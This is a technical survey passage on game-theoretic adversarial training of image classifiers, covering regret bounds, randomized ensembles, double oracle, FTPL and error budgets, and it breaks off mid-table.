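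Two networks trained from different random starting points can differ by many such swaps. Successive networks from one training run are usually much closer together, which may be why parameter averaging worked in the ResNet-50 experiments of Awasthi and colleagues, even though the theorem does not guarantee that averaging works.

### The difficulty of finding one good network

A single network that matches the mixture may not exist, as in the example. Chen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the best single network in general, even given an oracle that solves every weighted problem.

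Their proof encodes set packing, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a collection of sets drawn from K elements, the task is to find s sets that have no element in common, where s is less than K/4. Each element becomes an attack, and the learner, instead of choosing a network, chooses s items from a list. The list has two kinds of items:

- **Specialist items.** For each attack i there are s items with a loss of 1/s under attack i and zero under every other attack.
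- **Set items.** For each set there is one item, with a loss of 2/K under the attacks in that set and only 1/(sK) under the others.

The oracle only has to find the least likely attack, which has a probability of at most 1/K, and return that attack's s specialist items. Their total loss is 1 under that attack and zero under the others. A uniform mixture of the K possible choices, one for each attack, has an expected loss of 1/K against every attack.

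A good single choice is much harder to find. If s sets have no element in common, choosing their items keeps the loss below 3/K under every attack. Otherwise, every choice has a loss of at least 4/K under some attack. Two overlapping sets contribute 2/K each to the attack they share, and even one specialist item contributes 1/s, which is more than 4/K. Anyone who could find a choice within 1/K of τ could therefore tell whether the packing exists. (The theorem as stated claims hardness for a wider margin, equal to s/K in this notation, but the proof supports only 1/K.)

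The result concerns specially built problems and leaves many questions about neural networks open. The margin 1/K shrinks as the list grows, so the proof does not rule out an efficient method that always gets within, say, 0.05 of τ. Ordinary training may also find a good compromise for a particular architecture. A designer who accepts a larger model can avoid the problem, because Chen and colleagues' ensemble amounts to one network with an extra layer.

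### Why the last network is a poor substitute

In this game, the network from the final round is not necessarily better to deploy than an earlier one, although training usually improves a network over time. The run keeps switching between the two specialists, and only the average of play across rounds approaches the equilibrium.

Stable attack weights do not solve this problem. If they settle at exactly 0.5 each, A and B tie for the lowest weighted loss, and the oracle may return either network, with a worst-attack loss of 0.80 or 0.70. The weights settled in Chen and colleagues' digit experiment, but this does not show that the last network was good.

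One might blame the sudden jumps between A and B, but gradual updates cycle as well. Let both players use multiplicative weights, with the learner shrinking the weights of networks that have high losses. Measure their distance from equilibrium (p*, q*) by

D_t = KL(p* ‖ p_t) + KL(q* ‖ q_t)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Substituting the updates and applying Jensen's inequality gives

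D_(t+1) − D_t ≥ η [M(p*, q_t) − M(p_t, q*)]

In the game with only A and B, the equilibrium mixture of networks has a loss of 0.5 against any attack probabilities, and the equilibrium mixture of attacks causes a loss of 0.5 against any mixture of the two networks. The bracket is therefore zero, so D never shrinks, and it grows in every round that does not start exactly at equilibrium. As a result, the strategies spiral outwards. With η = 0.5, a linear approximation near the equilibrium predicts that one circuit takes about 52 rounds and that D slightly more than doubles in that time.

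The average strategies behave differently because how close they are to optimal depends on each player's average regret. With a small step size and enough rounds, this regret is small, so the average strategies are close to optimal.

A designer who needs a single network should at least search the whole run for the one with the lowest worst-attack loss. How much performance this loses depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues tried the equivalent in influence maximisation, where the learner picks a few people in a social network to spread a message as widely as possible, and several versions of that social network are plausible. In three tests, the best single selection from the run had 99.5%, 85.5% and 50.9% of the mixture's worst-case reach. In a fourth test, small enough for an exhaustive search, the best selection from the run had 73% of the reach of the best possible selection.

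### The dispute over random draws

Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether drawing a classifier at random improves robustness. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued that it does in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They studied two-class problems in which the attacker chooses how to change each input and incurs a penalty λ for every input it changes. If neither the attacker nor the defender may randomise, the game has no equilibrium. The best attack pushes inputs just across the classifier's decision boundary. The defender's best reply is to relabel the region next to the boundary, but then that attack is no longer the best one.

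They then proved that for any single classifier h_1, a mixture has a lower worst-case risk. The mixture uses h_1 with probability α, which must be larger than both λ and 1 − λ, and otherwise uses h_2, the best reply to the optimal attack on h_1. An altered input that fools only h_2 succeeds with probability 1 − α, so the attacker's expected gain is smaller than the penalty λ. Adding h_2 therefore weakens attacks on h_1 without making attacks on h_2 worthwhile. As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1, and the advantage disappears.

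Pinot and colleagues used a PGD attack with no such penalty in their experiments. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second in the ordinary way on altered images that fooled the first, and drew the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under attack, against 42% for the adversarially trained network alone.

The gain disappeared under better attacks. Pinot and colleagues' attack averaged the two networks' raw scores, although the mixture draws one network and uses its decision. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, rebuilt the defence with a smaller network and attacked it by averaging the output probabilities instead. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 37.4%, below the 45.1% of a single adversarially trained network. The original attack was suspiciously weak, since images prepared against the first network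 alone had already lowered the mixture's accuracy to 54.6%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a more general flaw in attacks that follow the gradient of the average loss. For linear classifiers, such an attack targets a combination of the classifiers that may not match any of them. Suppose a mixture chooses with equal probability between two classifiers whose decision boundaries lie at right angles, each 0.9r from the input, and the attacker may move the input by r. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the mixture half the time. Moving diagonally between them covers only 0.71r towards each boundary and fools neither classifier.

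Their attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. It adjusts the altered input to fool the current network and keeps the adjustment if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. On CIFAR-10, mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' method were less robust to ARC than a single adversarially trained network in all five architectures tested.

Some mixtures may still be useful despite these failures. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, study when mixtures help and how to train them. They show that the error under attack is a convex, piecewise linear function of the sampling probabilities, so an iterative method can search for the best probabilities using each network's error rate.

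With two networks, the answer fits in a formula. Let b be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but cannot fool both with the same altered image. Let a be the share on which one altered image fools both, and c_1 and c_2 the shares on which the attacker can fool only the first or only the second. If the first network has probability α, the error is

a + b · max(α, 1 − α) + c_1 α + c_2 (1 − α)

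The minimum is always at α = 0, 1/2 or 1. Alone, the networks have errors a + b + c_1 and a + b + c_2, so an even mixture beats both exactly when b is larger than the difference between their errors. Two equally robust networks with different weaknesses are good candidates for mixing.

Pinot and colleagues' two networks are a poor pair. The second was never trained against attacks on itself, and ordinary training left a CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy under attack. If the second network is similarly weak, its error under attack is near 100%. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error of about 55%, so b would have to exceed 45%. The attacker would have to be unable to fool both networks at once on most of the images where it can fool the first.

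#### Two classes and more

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) address the conflicting findings in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They give conditions under which a mixture beats every classifier in the set it draws from, but they also describe a larger set containing a deterministic classifier that matches the mixture.

For two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty, averaging over thresholds shows why such a classifier exists. Let p(x) be the probability that the mixture answers +1, and let a deterministic classifier answer +1 when p(x) exceeds a threshold u between 0 and 1. Suppose an input has the label +1 and the attacker can push p(x) as low as 0.3. The mixture then errs with probability 0.7, and the deterministic classifier errs for every u from 0.3 to 1, which is 70% of the possible thresholds. The same holds for the label −1, so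 the deterministic classifier's error, averaged over all thresholds, equals the mixture's. At least one threshold must therefore give an error no higher than the mixture's.

This is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' theorem because they penalize the attacker for its attempts. An attacker facing a deterministic classifier knows which attempts will succeed and is penalized only for those, whereas one facing a mixture is also penalized for attempts that fail.

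The threshold argument applies when each input has a single permitted set, which may be the union of several sets. It does not extend to the worst-attack loss, because the best threshold for one attack may be bad for another.

It also fails with three classes. In one example, three equally common images come from different classes, and an attacker can alter any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier can give each shared picture only one label, so the attacker can fool it on at least two of the three images, an error of 67%. A random classifier that picks evenly between the two possible labels is wrong half the time on each image. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to analyse problems with discrete data and more than two classes, and conclude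 that randomisation can play a crucial role in them. Whether this matters in practice for photographs depends on how often three classes overlap in this way within the usual limits on the attacker's changes.

### Margin boosting

Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids random draws by using a game to build an ensemble. The attacker's options are all combinations of a training image, a wrong label and a permitted change to the image. The attacker gains 1 if the network predicts that wrong label, loses 1 if it predicts the correct one, and gets 0 otherwise. In each round, the attacker weights its options by the exponential of their past payoffs, and the learner adds the network that does best against those weights. The final classifier takes a vote among these networks.

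The vote classifies every altered training image correctly if, for any weighting of the attacker's options, some network predicts the correct label noticeably more often than the designated wrong one. Zhang and colleagues prove that no boosting method can guarantee this result under a weaker condition. They also show that the vote's smallest margin falls short of the best possible one by at most order d log(nK/r)/√T, where d is the number of pixel values, n the number of training images, K here the number of classes and r the attack limit. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so even without the logarithm, the bound is uninformative until T reaches about nine million.

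The practical version replaces the exponential weights with a PGD search against every network trained so far and the one still in training. Each new network starts from the previous network's parameters, and the ensemble averages the networks' scores. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with an l-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Model | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Margin boosting, one ResNet-18 | 81.3% | 51.9% |
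| Margin boosting, five ResNet-18s | 86.2% | 54.4% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| One ResNet-152 of similar total size | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| Five ResNet-18s, earlier boosting method | 82.8% | 53.3% |

Going from one network to five adds 2.5 points of accuracy under attack and 4.8 on unaltered images, but takes five times the computation. Boosting also beats the two models of similar size, so the gain does not come from size alone. The comparison has no error bars, and Zhang and colleagues tested the ensembles only with 20-step PGD, not with AutoAttack. Better attacks have defeated many earlier ensemble defences, so a lead of about one point over the earlier boosting method is weak evidence that the newer method is better.

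### Reweighting networks during use

A fixed mixture protects against the worst attack even if the attacker never uses that attack. If the attacker in the example only uses attack 1, the mixture loses 0.5 per use, while network A alone would lose 0.2. The designer can adapt to the attacker by running multiplicative weights on the networks after deployment, which lowers each network's weight according to its latest loss.

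The same regret bound shows that, with the best step size, the average expected loss over T uses exceeds that of the best single network in hindsight by at most sqrt(ln N / (2T)), where N is the number of networks. For networks A, B and C over 1,000 uses, this margin is about 0.023. If the attacker always uses attack 1, the average is at most 0.2 + 0.023. If the attacker keeps switching attacks, the average is at most 0.5 + 0.023, as long as the attacker chooses each attack before seeing which network was drawn.

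The update requires every network's loss after each use, but the correct label is rarely available once an image classifier is in service. The idea suits control tasks better, because the results of the system's actions can be measured. PROTECTED (2024) reweights a set of policies, or rules for choosing actions, during use. A controller normally gets feedback only on the policy it followed. With this bandit feedback it needs more rounds to adapt, so a small set of policies is an advantage.

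## Handling attacks that cannot be listed

With multiplicative weights, a longer list of attacks adds few rounds but increases the computation in each one. In the extreme case, every altered image counts as a separate attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the usual l-infinity limit lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps in either direction. That gives 17 options per value and about 10^3780 altered images. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 8,700, so with the best step size, 1.7 million rounds would bring the regret error down to 0.05.

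But each round would require calculating the loss on all 10^3780 images, which no computer could do even once. Either the list has to stay short, or the attacker needs a way to find the damaging options without measuring the rest.

### Grouping attacks into families

The simplest solution is to keep weights for a few broad families and let attack search handle everything inside each family. Awasthi and colleagues' six attacks already work this way, since each one stands for a vast set of altered images. A family can also include rotations by any angle, or every blend that splits one budget between two attacks. The procedure is:

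1. Divide the attacks into K families, such as pixel noise, spatial changes and weather effects.
2. For each validation image, search the whole family, including settings such as the angle or the split of the budget, and record the highest loss.
3. Average these losses to get the family's L_i(θ), and update the K weights as before.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues then holds with K as the number of families, as long as the search finds a near-worst attack in each family.

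Grouping also changes the objective. Within a family, the attacker chooses separately for each image, so the family's loss is a union loss. The designer therefore minimises the worst-attack loss if every attack has its own family, and the union loss if all attacks are in one family. As in the four-image example, merging two attacks can double the error if they fool the network on different images. A sensible rule is to group attacks that a single opponent could choose between for each image.

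### Separate weights for each input's alterations

In some problems, each input has a short list of possible alterations. A spam filter, for example, might face ten rewordings of every message. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) designed an algorithm for such problems when there are two classes, and Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, extended it to more classes and to numerical predictions. The algorithm assumes that each of the n training inputs has at most k alterations, all known during training, and that a training oracle can find the classifier with the lowest weighted error.

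1. Give every alteration of every input the weight 1.
2. For each input, divide the weights of its alterations by their sum to get probabilities.
3. Have the oracle train a classifier on all the altered inputs, weighted by these probabilities.
4. Multiply each alteration's weight by 1 + η times the classifier's loss on it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, and return the uniform mixture of the T classifiers.

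The guarantee covers the union loss because the attacker may choose a different alteration for each input. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' theorem, the attacker must alter the input before the draw.

In the theorem stated by Attias and colleagues, 4n ln k / ε² rounds are enough for both players to be within ε of optimal on the training set. With n = 50,000 inputs, k = 10 alterations of each and ε = 0.05, that is 184 million rounds. The factor n is unnecessary because multiplicative weights runs separately for each input, so the same regret bound holds for each input and for their average. With the exponential update and the best step size, ln k / (2ε²) rounds are enough, or 461 in this example. Each round still requires computing 500,000 losses, one for each altered input.

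The number of alterations matters much more for generalisation, meaning performance on inputs outside the training set. For two classes, Attias and colleagues prove that the loss on new inputs is within ε of the training loss if the number of training inputs is of order

(k ln k · VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The bound holds for every mixture, however many classifiers it contains. Increasing the number of alterations per input from 10 to 100 multiplies k ln k by 20. The earlier bound of Feige and colleagues did not depend on k, but it grew with 1/ε⁴ and required a finite set of classifiers. Both are upper bounds, so they do not show that real training needs this much data.

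### Attacks described by a few parameters

Chen and colleagues also extend their algorithm to attacks described by a vector w of adjustable parameters. The set of allowed vectors must be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. The payoff L(θ, w) must be concave in w, and it may change by no more than the distance that w moves. The attacker then needs a gradient instead of a list of losses:

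1. Call the training oracle on the current parameters w_t, which returns a network θ_t.
2. Compute the gradient of L(θ_t, w) with respect to w at w_t, and add it to a running sum.
3. Multiply the sum by η, and take the nearest allowed vector as w_(t+1).
4. Repeat for T rounds, and return the uniform mixture of the networks.

The worst expected loss of this mixture is at most ατ + D·sqrt(2/T), where D is the length of the longest allowed vector. With D = 1 and a perfect oracle, 800 rounds reduce the regret error to 0.05, and each round requires only one gradient.

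K does not appear explicitly in the error bound, but the bound can still depend on K through the limit on how fast the payoff may change. A fixed list of attacks is a special case in which w holds the K attack probabilities. The gradient then consists of the K attack losses, and its length can reach √K. Rescaling the payoffs to meet the limit makes the error bound √(2K/T). For a million attacks, this bound requires 800 million rounds, compared with 2,764 for multiplicative weights at the same error.

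Concavity is the harder condition to meet. It requires the payoff halfway between two attacks to be at least the average of their payoffs. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies it when it is made 10% brighter or 10% darker. Both changes have a payoff of 1, but their midpoint, the unaltered image, has a payoff of 0. An attacker starting there may find no gradient to follow. Even for a linear classifier with two classes, cross-entropy is convex in the input, while the theorem requires concavity.

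Concavity holds for parameters that describe proportions, such as the shares of foggy and rainy images in a dataset, because the average loss is linear in those shares. It also holds for a probability distribution over alterations, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities.

### Growing the list with double oracle

Most attacks on a long list may never matter, so the double oracle algorithm starts with a few options for each player and adds others only when they prove useful. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it for finite games in 2003, and *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extended it to infinite games. The algorithm needs a training oracle and an attack oracle, which is assumed to return the most damaging attack for a given network or mixture of networks.

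1. Start with a few networks and a few attacks.
2. Measure the loss of every network under every attack, and find the equilibrium of this small game with a linear program.
3. Have the training oracle find the best network against the equilibrium mix of attacks, drawing on all possible networks.
4. Have the attack oracle find the worst attack against the equilibrium mixture of networks, drawing on all possible attacks.
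5. Stop if the loss in step 4 exceeds the loss in step 3 by no more than ε. Otherwise, add the new network and the new attack to the small game and go back to step 2.

The two losses give a lower and an upper bound on the value of the full game. When the procedure stops, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

In the game with networks A, B and C, suppose the designer knows only attack 1 and has trained network A against it.

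| Networks | Attacks | Equilibrium of the small game | Best network against the attack mix | Worst attack on the network mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A against attack 1 | A, loss 0.20 | Attack 2, loss 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A | 1, 2 | A against attack 2 | B, loss 0.30 | Attack 2, loss 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 1, 2 | A 0.4 and B 0.6, attacks 0.5 each | A or B, loss 0.50 | Either attack, loss 0.50 | 0 |

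The attack oracle finds attack 2 because it does the most damage to A. The attacker in the small game then puts all its weight on attack 2, and the training oracle returns B. With both networks and both attacks available, the equilibrium has an even mix of attacks and a value of 0.50, and neither oracle can improve on it. C never enters the game, so the designer doesn't have to train it.

Adam and colleagues prove that double oracle finds an equilibrium of any finite game in finitely many steps. If the options form closed and bounded sets of vectors and the payoff is continuous, double oracle comes within any chosen ε > 0 of equilibrium in finitely many steps, using finitely many options. This is useful because some continuous games have no exact equilibrium with finitely many options.

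The theorem gives no convergence rate, however. For finite games, the proof relies only on the players eventually running out of options, so the procedure might have to add nearly all of them. The gap can also grow from one step to the next. In Adam and colleagues' experiments, double oracle converged faster than fictitious play. In one game with a single parameter per player, double oracle ended with four options in one player's mixture, while fictitious play seemed to be approaching a continuous distribution with peaks at those four points. The players in these experiments had exact or nearly exact best responses, which are not available for deep networks.

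The stopping test is unreliable when the oracles are imperfect. If the attack search falls short of the highest loss by γ and training ends δ above the lowest loss, the true gap can exceed the measured gap by γ + δ. A small measured gap may therefore mean only that the search has stopped finding new attacks.

### When deep learning supplies the best responses

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which apply the same procedure to games where each option is a policy for choosing actions. PSRO uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to find an approximate best response instead of an exact one, and gets the payoffs by playing the policies against one another. Researchers have used PSRO and its variants for Barrage Stratego and StarCraft, which have far too many policies to list.

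Each new policy may be good only against the opponents it met in training. In the extreme case, it trains only against the newest opponent. In the example, A would then lead to attack 2, attack 2 to B, B to attack 1, and attack 1 back to A, and the cycle would repeat. Even the equilibrium mix can put all its weight on a new attack, as in the second row of the double oracle table, where attack 1 has no weight. This does no harm if the designer keeps both A and B and can mix them, but a designer who keeps training a single network would lose its robustness to attack 1. Giving every older option a minimum probability reduces this risk, and Lanctot and colleagues did this in one version of PSRO.

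A policy that plays well against the policies on the list may still play badly against others. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs not used in training. Over 1,000 throws, PSRO with reinforcement learning lost to the programs by an average of 109 points and to the strongest one by 423. Throwing at random would have broken even on average. When a language model wrote the policies as code instead, they won on average, and their worst loss was between 25 and 67 points, depending on the version. The overall procedure was similar, so the quality of the best responses probably explains much of the difference.

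### Putting the weights on the networks

If the networks are few and the attacks are unlimited, the designer can put the weights on the networks. Perdomo and Singer do this to find the best random attack on a fixed set of n networks. They handle each image separately:

1. Give every network the same probability.
2. Search for the altered image within the limit that causes the highest expected error under the current probabilities.
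3. Lower the probability of each network that this image fools, so that the next search concentrates on the others.
4. Repeat for T rounds, and draw one of the T altered images at random as the attack.

If the search is perfect, the attack comes within ε of equilibrium after on the order of ln n / ε² rounds. Each round measures only n losses, so the only hard part is step 2.

For n linear classifiers and c classes, an exact search divides the input space into c^n regions, one for each combination of predictions, and finds the smallest change that reaches each region. Five classifiers and three classes give 243 regions. The problem becomes NP-hard if the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, even for two classes. Perdomo and Singer therefore replace the error with a loss that is zero once the input fools a classifier and positive otherwise, and they use PGD to reduce the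 weighted sum of these losses. This provably works well for two-class linear classifiers if a single change within the limit can fool all of them, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

The tests used five linear classifiers for three MNIST digits and five standard ImageNet networks, with 100 images in each test. Each linear classifier was trained with a random 75% of the pixels hidden, so that the five would differ. The table gives accuracy under attack. "Average" is the mean over the five classifiers, and "best" uses whichever classifier does best on each image.

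| Attack | MNIST: average | MNIST: best | ImageNet: average | ImageNet: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single classifier | 80% | 100% | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on an ensemble of all five | 31.4% | 55% | 26.2% | 55% |
| One round of the method | 12% (exact search) | 30% (exact search) | 16.2% | 36% |
| Many rounds, PGD search | 34.6% | 52% | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| Many rounds, exact search | 13.4% | 16.8% | – | – |

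On ImageNet, randomising between altered images lowers the best classifier's accuracy from 36% to 24.2% but hardly changes the average. Randomising mainly stops the learner from relying on the one network that a particular alteration fails to fool. With only 100 images, each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points, but the lead over the ensemble attack is much larger.

The choice of search method matters on MNIST, where one round with exact search leaves the best classifier with 30% accuracy, while many rounds with PGD leave it with 52%. Perdomo and Singer set the limit on changes to an image so that, for some images, no allowed change would fool every classifier. The guarantee for the PGD search does not apply to those images.

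Their method attacks existing networks and does not train new ones, but it could generate the attacker's responses to mixtures of networks in a double oracle run.

### Perturbing past payoffs

A simpler rule for the attacker is to play whichever attack would have done the most damage so far. Finding this attack takes a single search over the past networks, with no list or weights. But the learner can predict the choice. In the example, suppose the attacker starts with attack 1 and breaks ties in its favor. The attacks over five rounds are then 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, and the learner responds with A, B, B, A, B. The attacker earns a total of 1.3, but playing either attack in every round would have earned 2.5 against the same networks. The average regret is 0.24, and it never shrinks because the same five rounds then repeat. The networks happen to appear in their equilibrium proportions, but a regret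 bound cannot guarantee this.

Follow the perturbed leader (FTPL) makes the choice less predictable by adding random noise to the totals. On a short list, with a particular kind of noise known as Gumbel noise, each attack has the same probability of coming out on top as under multiplicative weights. With attacks that cannot be listed, nobody can draw separate noise for each one. FTPL instead describes an attack by a vector v and draws a single random vector σ of the same length:

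1. Draw each entry of σ from an exponential distribution.
2. Have the attack oracle find the v that maximises Σ_s L(θ_s, v) + ⟨σ, v⟩ over all past networks θ_s.
3. Repeat with new draws of σ to get a sample of attacks.
4. Train the next network against this sample and add it to the past networks.

The learner trains against a sample because the regret bound applies to an attacker whose draw the learner cannot predict. The payoff and the set of allowed vectors must be bounded, and the payoff may change only at a limited rate as v changes, but it need not be concave. Under these conditions, Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2019) proved in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* that the average regret falls at a rate of T^(−1/3). Suggala and Netrapalli (2020) improved the rate to T^(−1/2), the best possible, in *Online Non-Convex Learning*. Halving the regret takes eight times as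 many rounds at the first rate and four times as many at the second. Both bounds also grow with the number of entries in v.

These results seem to conflict with a lower bound in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* by Hazan and Koren (2016). The paper considers a learner with N options and an oracle that instantly finds the best one in hindsight. Even with this oracle, no algorithm can achieve low regret in every such problem without computation of order √N. For 10^12 attacks, that is about a million steps, far fewer than measuring every attack would take but far more than ln N ≈ 28. Finding the value of a game takes computation of the same order, even if both players have such oracles.

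The lower bound applies to options with no structure, where knowing one attack's payoff doesn't help predict another's. FTPL requires similar vectors to have similar payoffs, and its oracle must handle the noise term. Rotations by 10 and 11 degrees meet the payoff requirement much better than a million unrelated computer programs would.

FTPL does not produce one good final network either. In *Follow the Neurally-Perturbed Leader for Adversarial Training*, Azarafrooz (2020) ran it on matching pennies, a simple two-player game, and found that the players' strategies kept circling the equilibrium while their averages approached it. The designer therefore has to keep the past networks, which the attack search also needs. In round 100, each step of that search runs 99 networks. PGD may also fail to find the best v, and the proofs apply only if the v it finds is nearly as good.

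### Attackers as distributions and generators

The attacker can also keep a probability distribution over a continuous range of attacks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* by Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) studies a game in which the attacker may move each input at random within a fixed distance and the learner may randomise over networks. It shows that if the loss is bounded and never drops suddenly at a single altered input, the order of play does not matter, and strategies exist that are as close to equilibrium as desired. The error rate meets these conditions if an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as a mistake.

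For an exact equilibrium, the set of network parameters must also be closed and bounded, and the loss must never jump upwards at a single parameter setting. Cross-entropy meets these conditions if the inputs and parameters stay within fixed limits, because it is then continuous and bounded. This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' proof that no equilibrium exists when the players cannot randomise.

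Entropic mirror descent is a way to search for such an equilibrium. It is multiplicative weights with a probability density q_t in place of a list of weights:

q_(t+1)(v) ∝ q_t(v) · exp(η L(θ_t, v))

Suppose v has d entries between 0 and 1, the density starts out uniform, and the payoff changes by at most r when no entry moves by more than r. Every attack then lies in a cube of side r that contains a fraction r^d of all attacks, and payoffs within the cube differ by at most r. The earlier regret proof still works with ln K replaced by d ln(1/r) and an error of r added to the bound. For r = 0.05 and a regret error of 0.05, an attack with three parameters, such as a rotation and two shifts, needs about 1,800 rounds, while an attack that changes 3,072 pixel values separately needs about 1.8 million.

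The attacker also has to draw samples from this density. A common method moves v along the gradient of the summed payoffs and adds random noise at each step. If several very different attacks work well, the method can stay near one of them for a long time.

#### Starting from a learned model of the attacker

Another option is to start from a realistic distribution of attacks and limit how far the attacker can depart from it. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) does this to plan patrols against poachers. A diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, learns from past data where poachers set traps. The planner then assumes that the true distribution may be any τ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learned distribution p, KL(τ ‖ p), is at most ρ.

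Ordinary double oracle does not work here because it mixes finitely many points, and their divergence from a continuous distribution is undefined. The planner therefore mixes whole distributions, treating each as one option. The worst distribution is a reweighted version of the learned one, so the planner can sample from it with the diffusion model. The paper proves that this version of double oracle comes within a chosen distance of equilibrium with high probability, using finitely many iterations and samples.

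The limit ρ also prevents the attacker from concentrating on a few rare attacks. To put all its probability on a set that the learned model gives probability s, the attacker needs a divergence of at least ln(1/s). With ρ = 1, that set must have a probability of at least 37% under the learned model. But this protection depends on the model's accuracy. On real poaching data, the diffusion model was only slightly more accurate than linear regression, with a squared error of 23.5 against 24.4.

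#### Training a network to attack

A generator attacker is a neural network that takes an input and its label and returns an alteration within the limit. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) alternates between training the generator and training the classifier, each against the other. The trained generator produces an attack in one pass, whereas PGD computes a new gradient at every step.

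Haldar and Song prove that, under smoothness conditions, a large enough generator can come close to the best attack on all but a small share of inputs. The error falls as w^(−s/d), where w measures the size of the generator, s the smoothness of the attack and d the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. With d = 20 and s = 2, halving the error takes a generator about 1,000 times as large. They also bound the gap between the classifier's loss under attack and its best possible value, and this bound shrinks as the training set grows. If s and d have these values for both the attack and the classifier, halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data.

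These results do not show that taking turns will work. Haldar and Song treat it as a way to reach an equilibrium, but a game between one classifier and one fixed attack function may have no equilibrium. If each side in the example responds only to the other's latest choice, the players repeat the same cycle as before.

A generator that also takes random noise as input could produce many different attacks, but ordinary training does not reward variety, because against any given network some single attack does at least as well as every mix. Against A, for example, attack 2 scores 0.80 and an even mix only 0.50. The generator can therefore end up producing nearly the same alteration whatever noise it receives, and the classifier then becomes robust to little besides that alteration.

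A reward for variety counteracts this. If the attacker maximises its expected payoff plus λ times the entropy of its distribution, its best reply gives each attack a probability proportional to exp(L_i/λ). Against A with λ = 0.5, attack 1 keeps a probability of 23%. The reward can lower the attacker's expected payoff by up to λ ln K, so a large λ makes the attacks more varied but weaker. Entropy is also hard to measure for a generator, which produces samples without their probabilities. Keeping earlier generators in the mix, as double oracle does, preserves some variety without measuring entropy, but adds none if they all found the same attack.

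## What the guarantee says about a deep network

Chen and colleagues' theorem for a fixed list assumes that the attacker measures every attack loss exactly and that each training run comes close to the best possible network. Nobody can confirm either condition for deep networks. A weaker guarantee still holds, with an error term for each way a real run departs from these conditions.

### An error budget

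The following short derivation is not a published theorem. It extends Chen and colleagues' proof to an attack search that sometimes misses the most damaging image. Let L̂_i(θ) be the loss that the search finds for attack i, and suppose it understates the true loss by at most γ:

L_i(θ) − γ ≤ L̂_i(θ) ≤ L_i(θ)

The second inequality always holds, because an image that the search returns cannot cause a higher loss than the worst permitted image. Suppose also that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that each network θ_t has a weighted true loss within δ of the minimum.

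1. Multiplicative weights runs on the measured losses, so the regret bound applies to them. For every attack i, the average of L̂_i(θ_t) over the rounds is at most ε above the average weighted measured loss.
2. The weighted measured loss is no larger than the weighted true loss, which is at most τ + δ in every round.
3. The average of L_i(θ_t) is at most γ above the average of L̂_i(θ_t).

Putting these together gives

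max over i of (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ τ + ε + δ + γ

The designer can compute ε from the run's records by subtracting the average weighted measured loss from the largest average measured loss. The result is often far below the theoretical bound. In the five-round example with networks A and B, it was 0.015, while the bound was 0.34. Computing δ would require the smallest weighted loss that any network attains, and computing γ would require the worst altered version of each image. No general method finds either for deep networks.

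After the run, the designer knows the mixture's largest average measured loss. The true value is at most γ higher, so γ is the only one of the three terms that affects claims about how robust the mixture is. The terms ε and δ matter for the comparison with τ, which indicates whether a better network might exist.

The same bound holds if δ refers to the measured losses, since the best network's measured losses are also at most τ. Training can then reduce δ by producing a network that makes the search fail, which lowers the measured losses but increases γ.

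So far, all losses refer to the training images. If the mixture's loss under any attack is at most g higher on new images, the bound for new images becomes τ + ε + δ + γ + g. τ is still the optimum on the training images, but with 50,000 images, six attacks and error rates as losses, it is at most 0.7 percentage points above the optimum for new images, with 95% confidence. The larger risk is g, because the networks were fitted to the training images.

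### The order of moves

The regret bound behind ε assumes a non-anticipatory opponent, a condition that is easy to break. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017, revised 2021) defines this opponent as one that may react to everything in earlier rounds but does not know the player's random draw in the current round. An anticipatory opponent also knows that draw, and many regret bounds fail against it.

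In adversarial training, the attacker has the regret bound and the learner is its opponent. The learner moves second, so it matters whether it sees the attacker's probabilities or a single attack drawn from them. Consider three new networks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network D | 0 | 1 |
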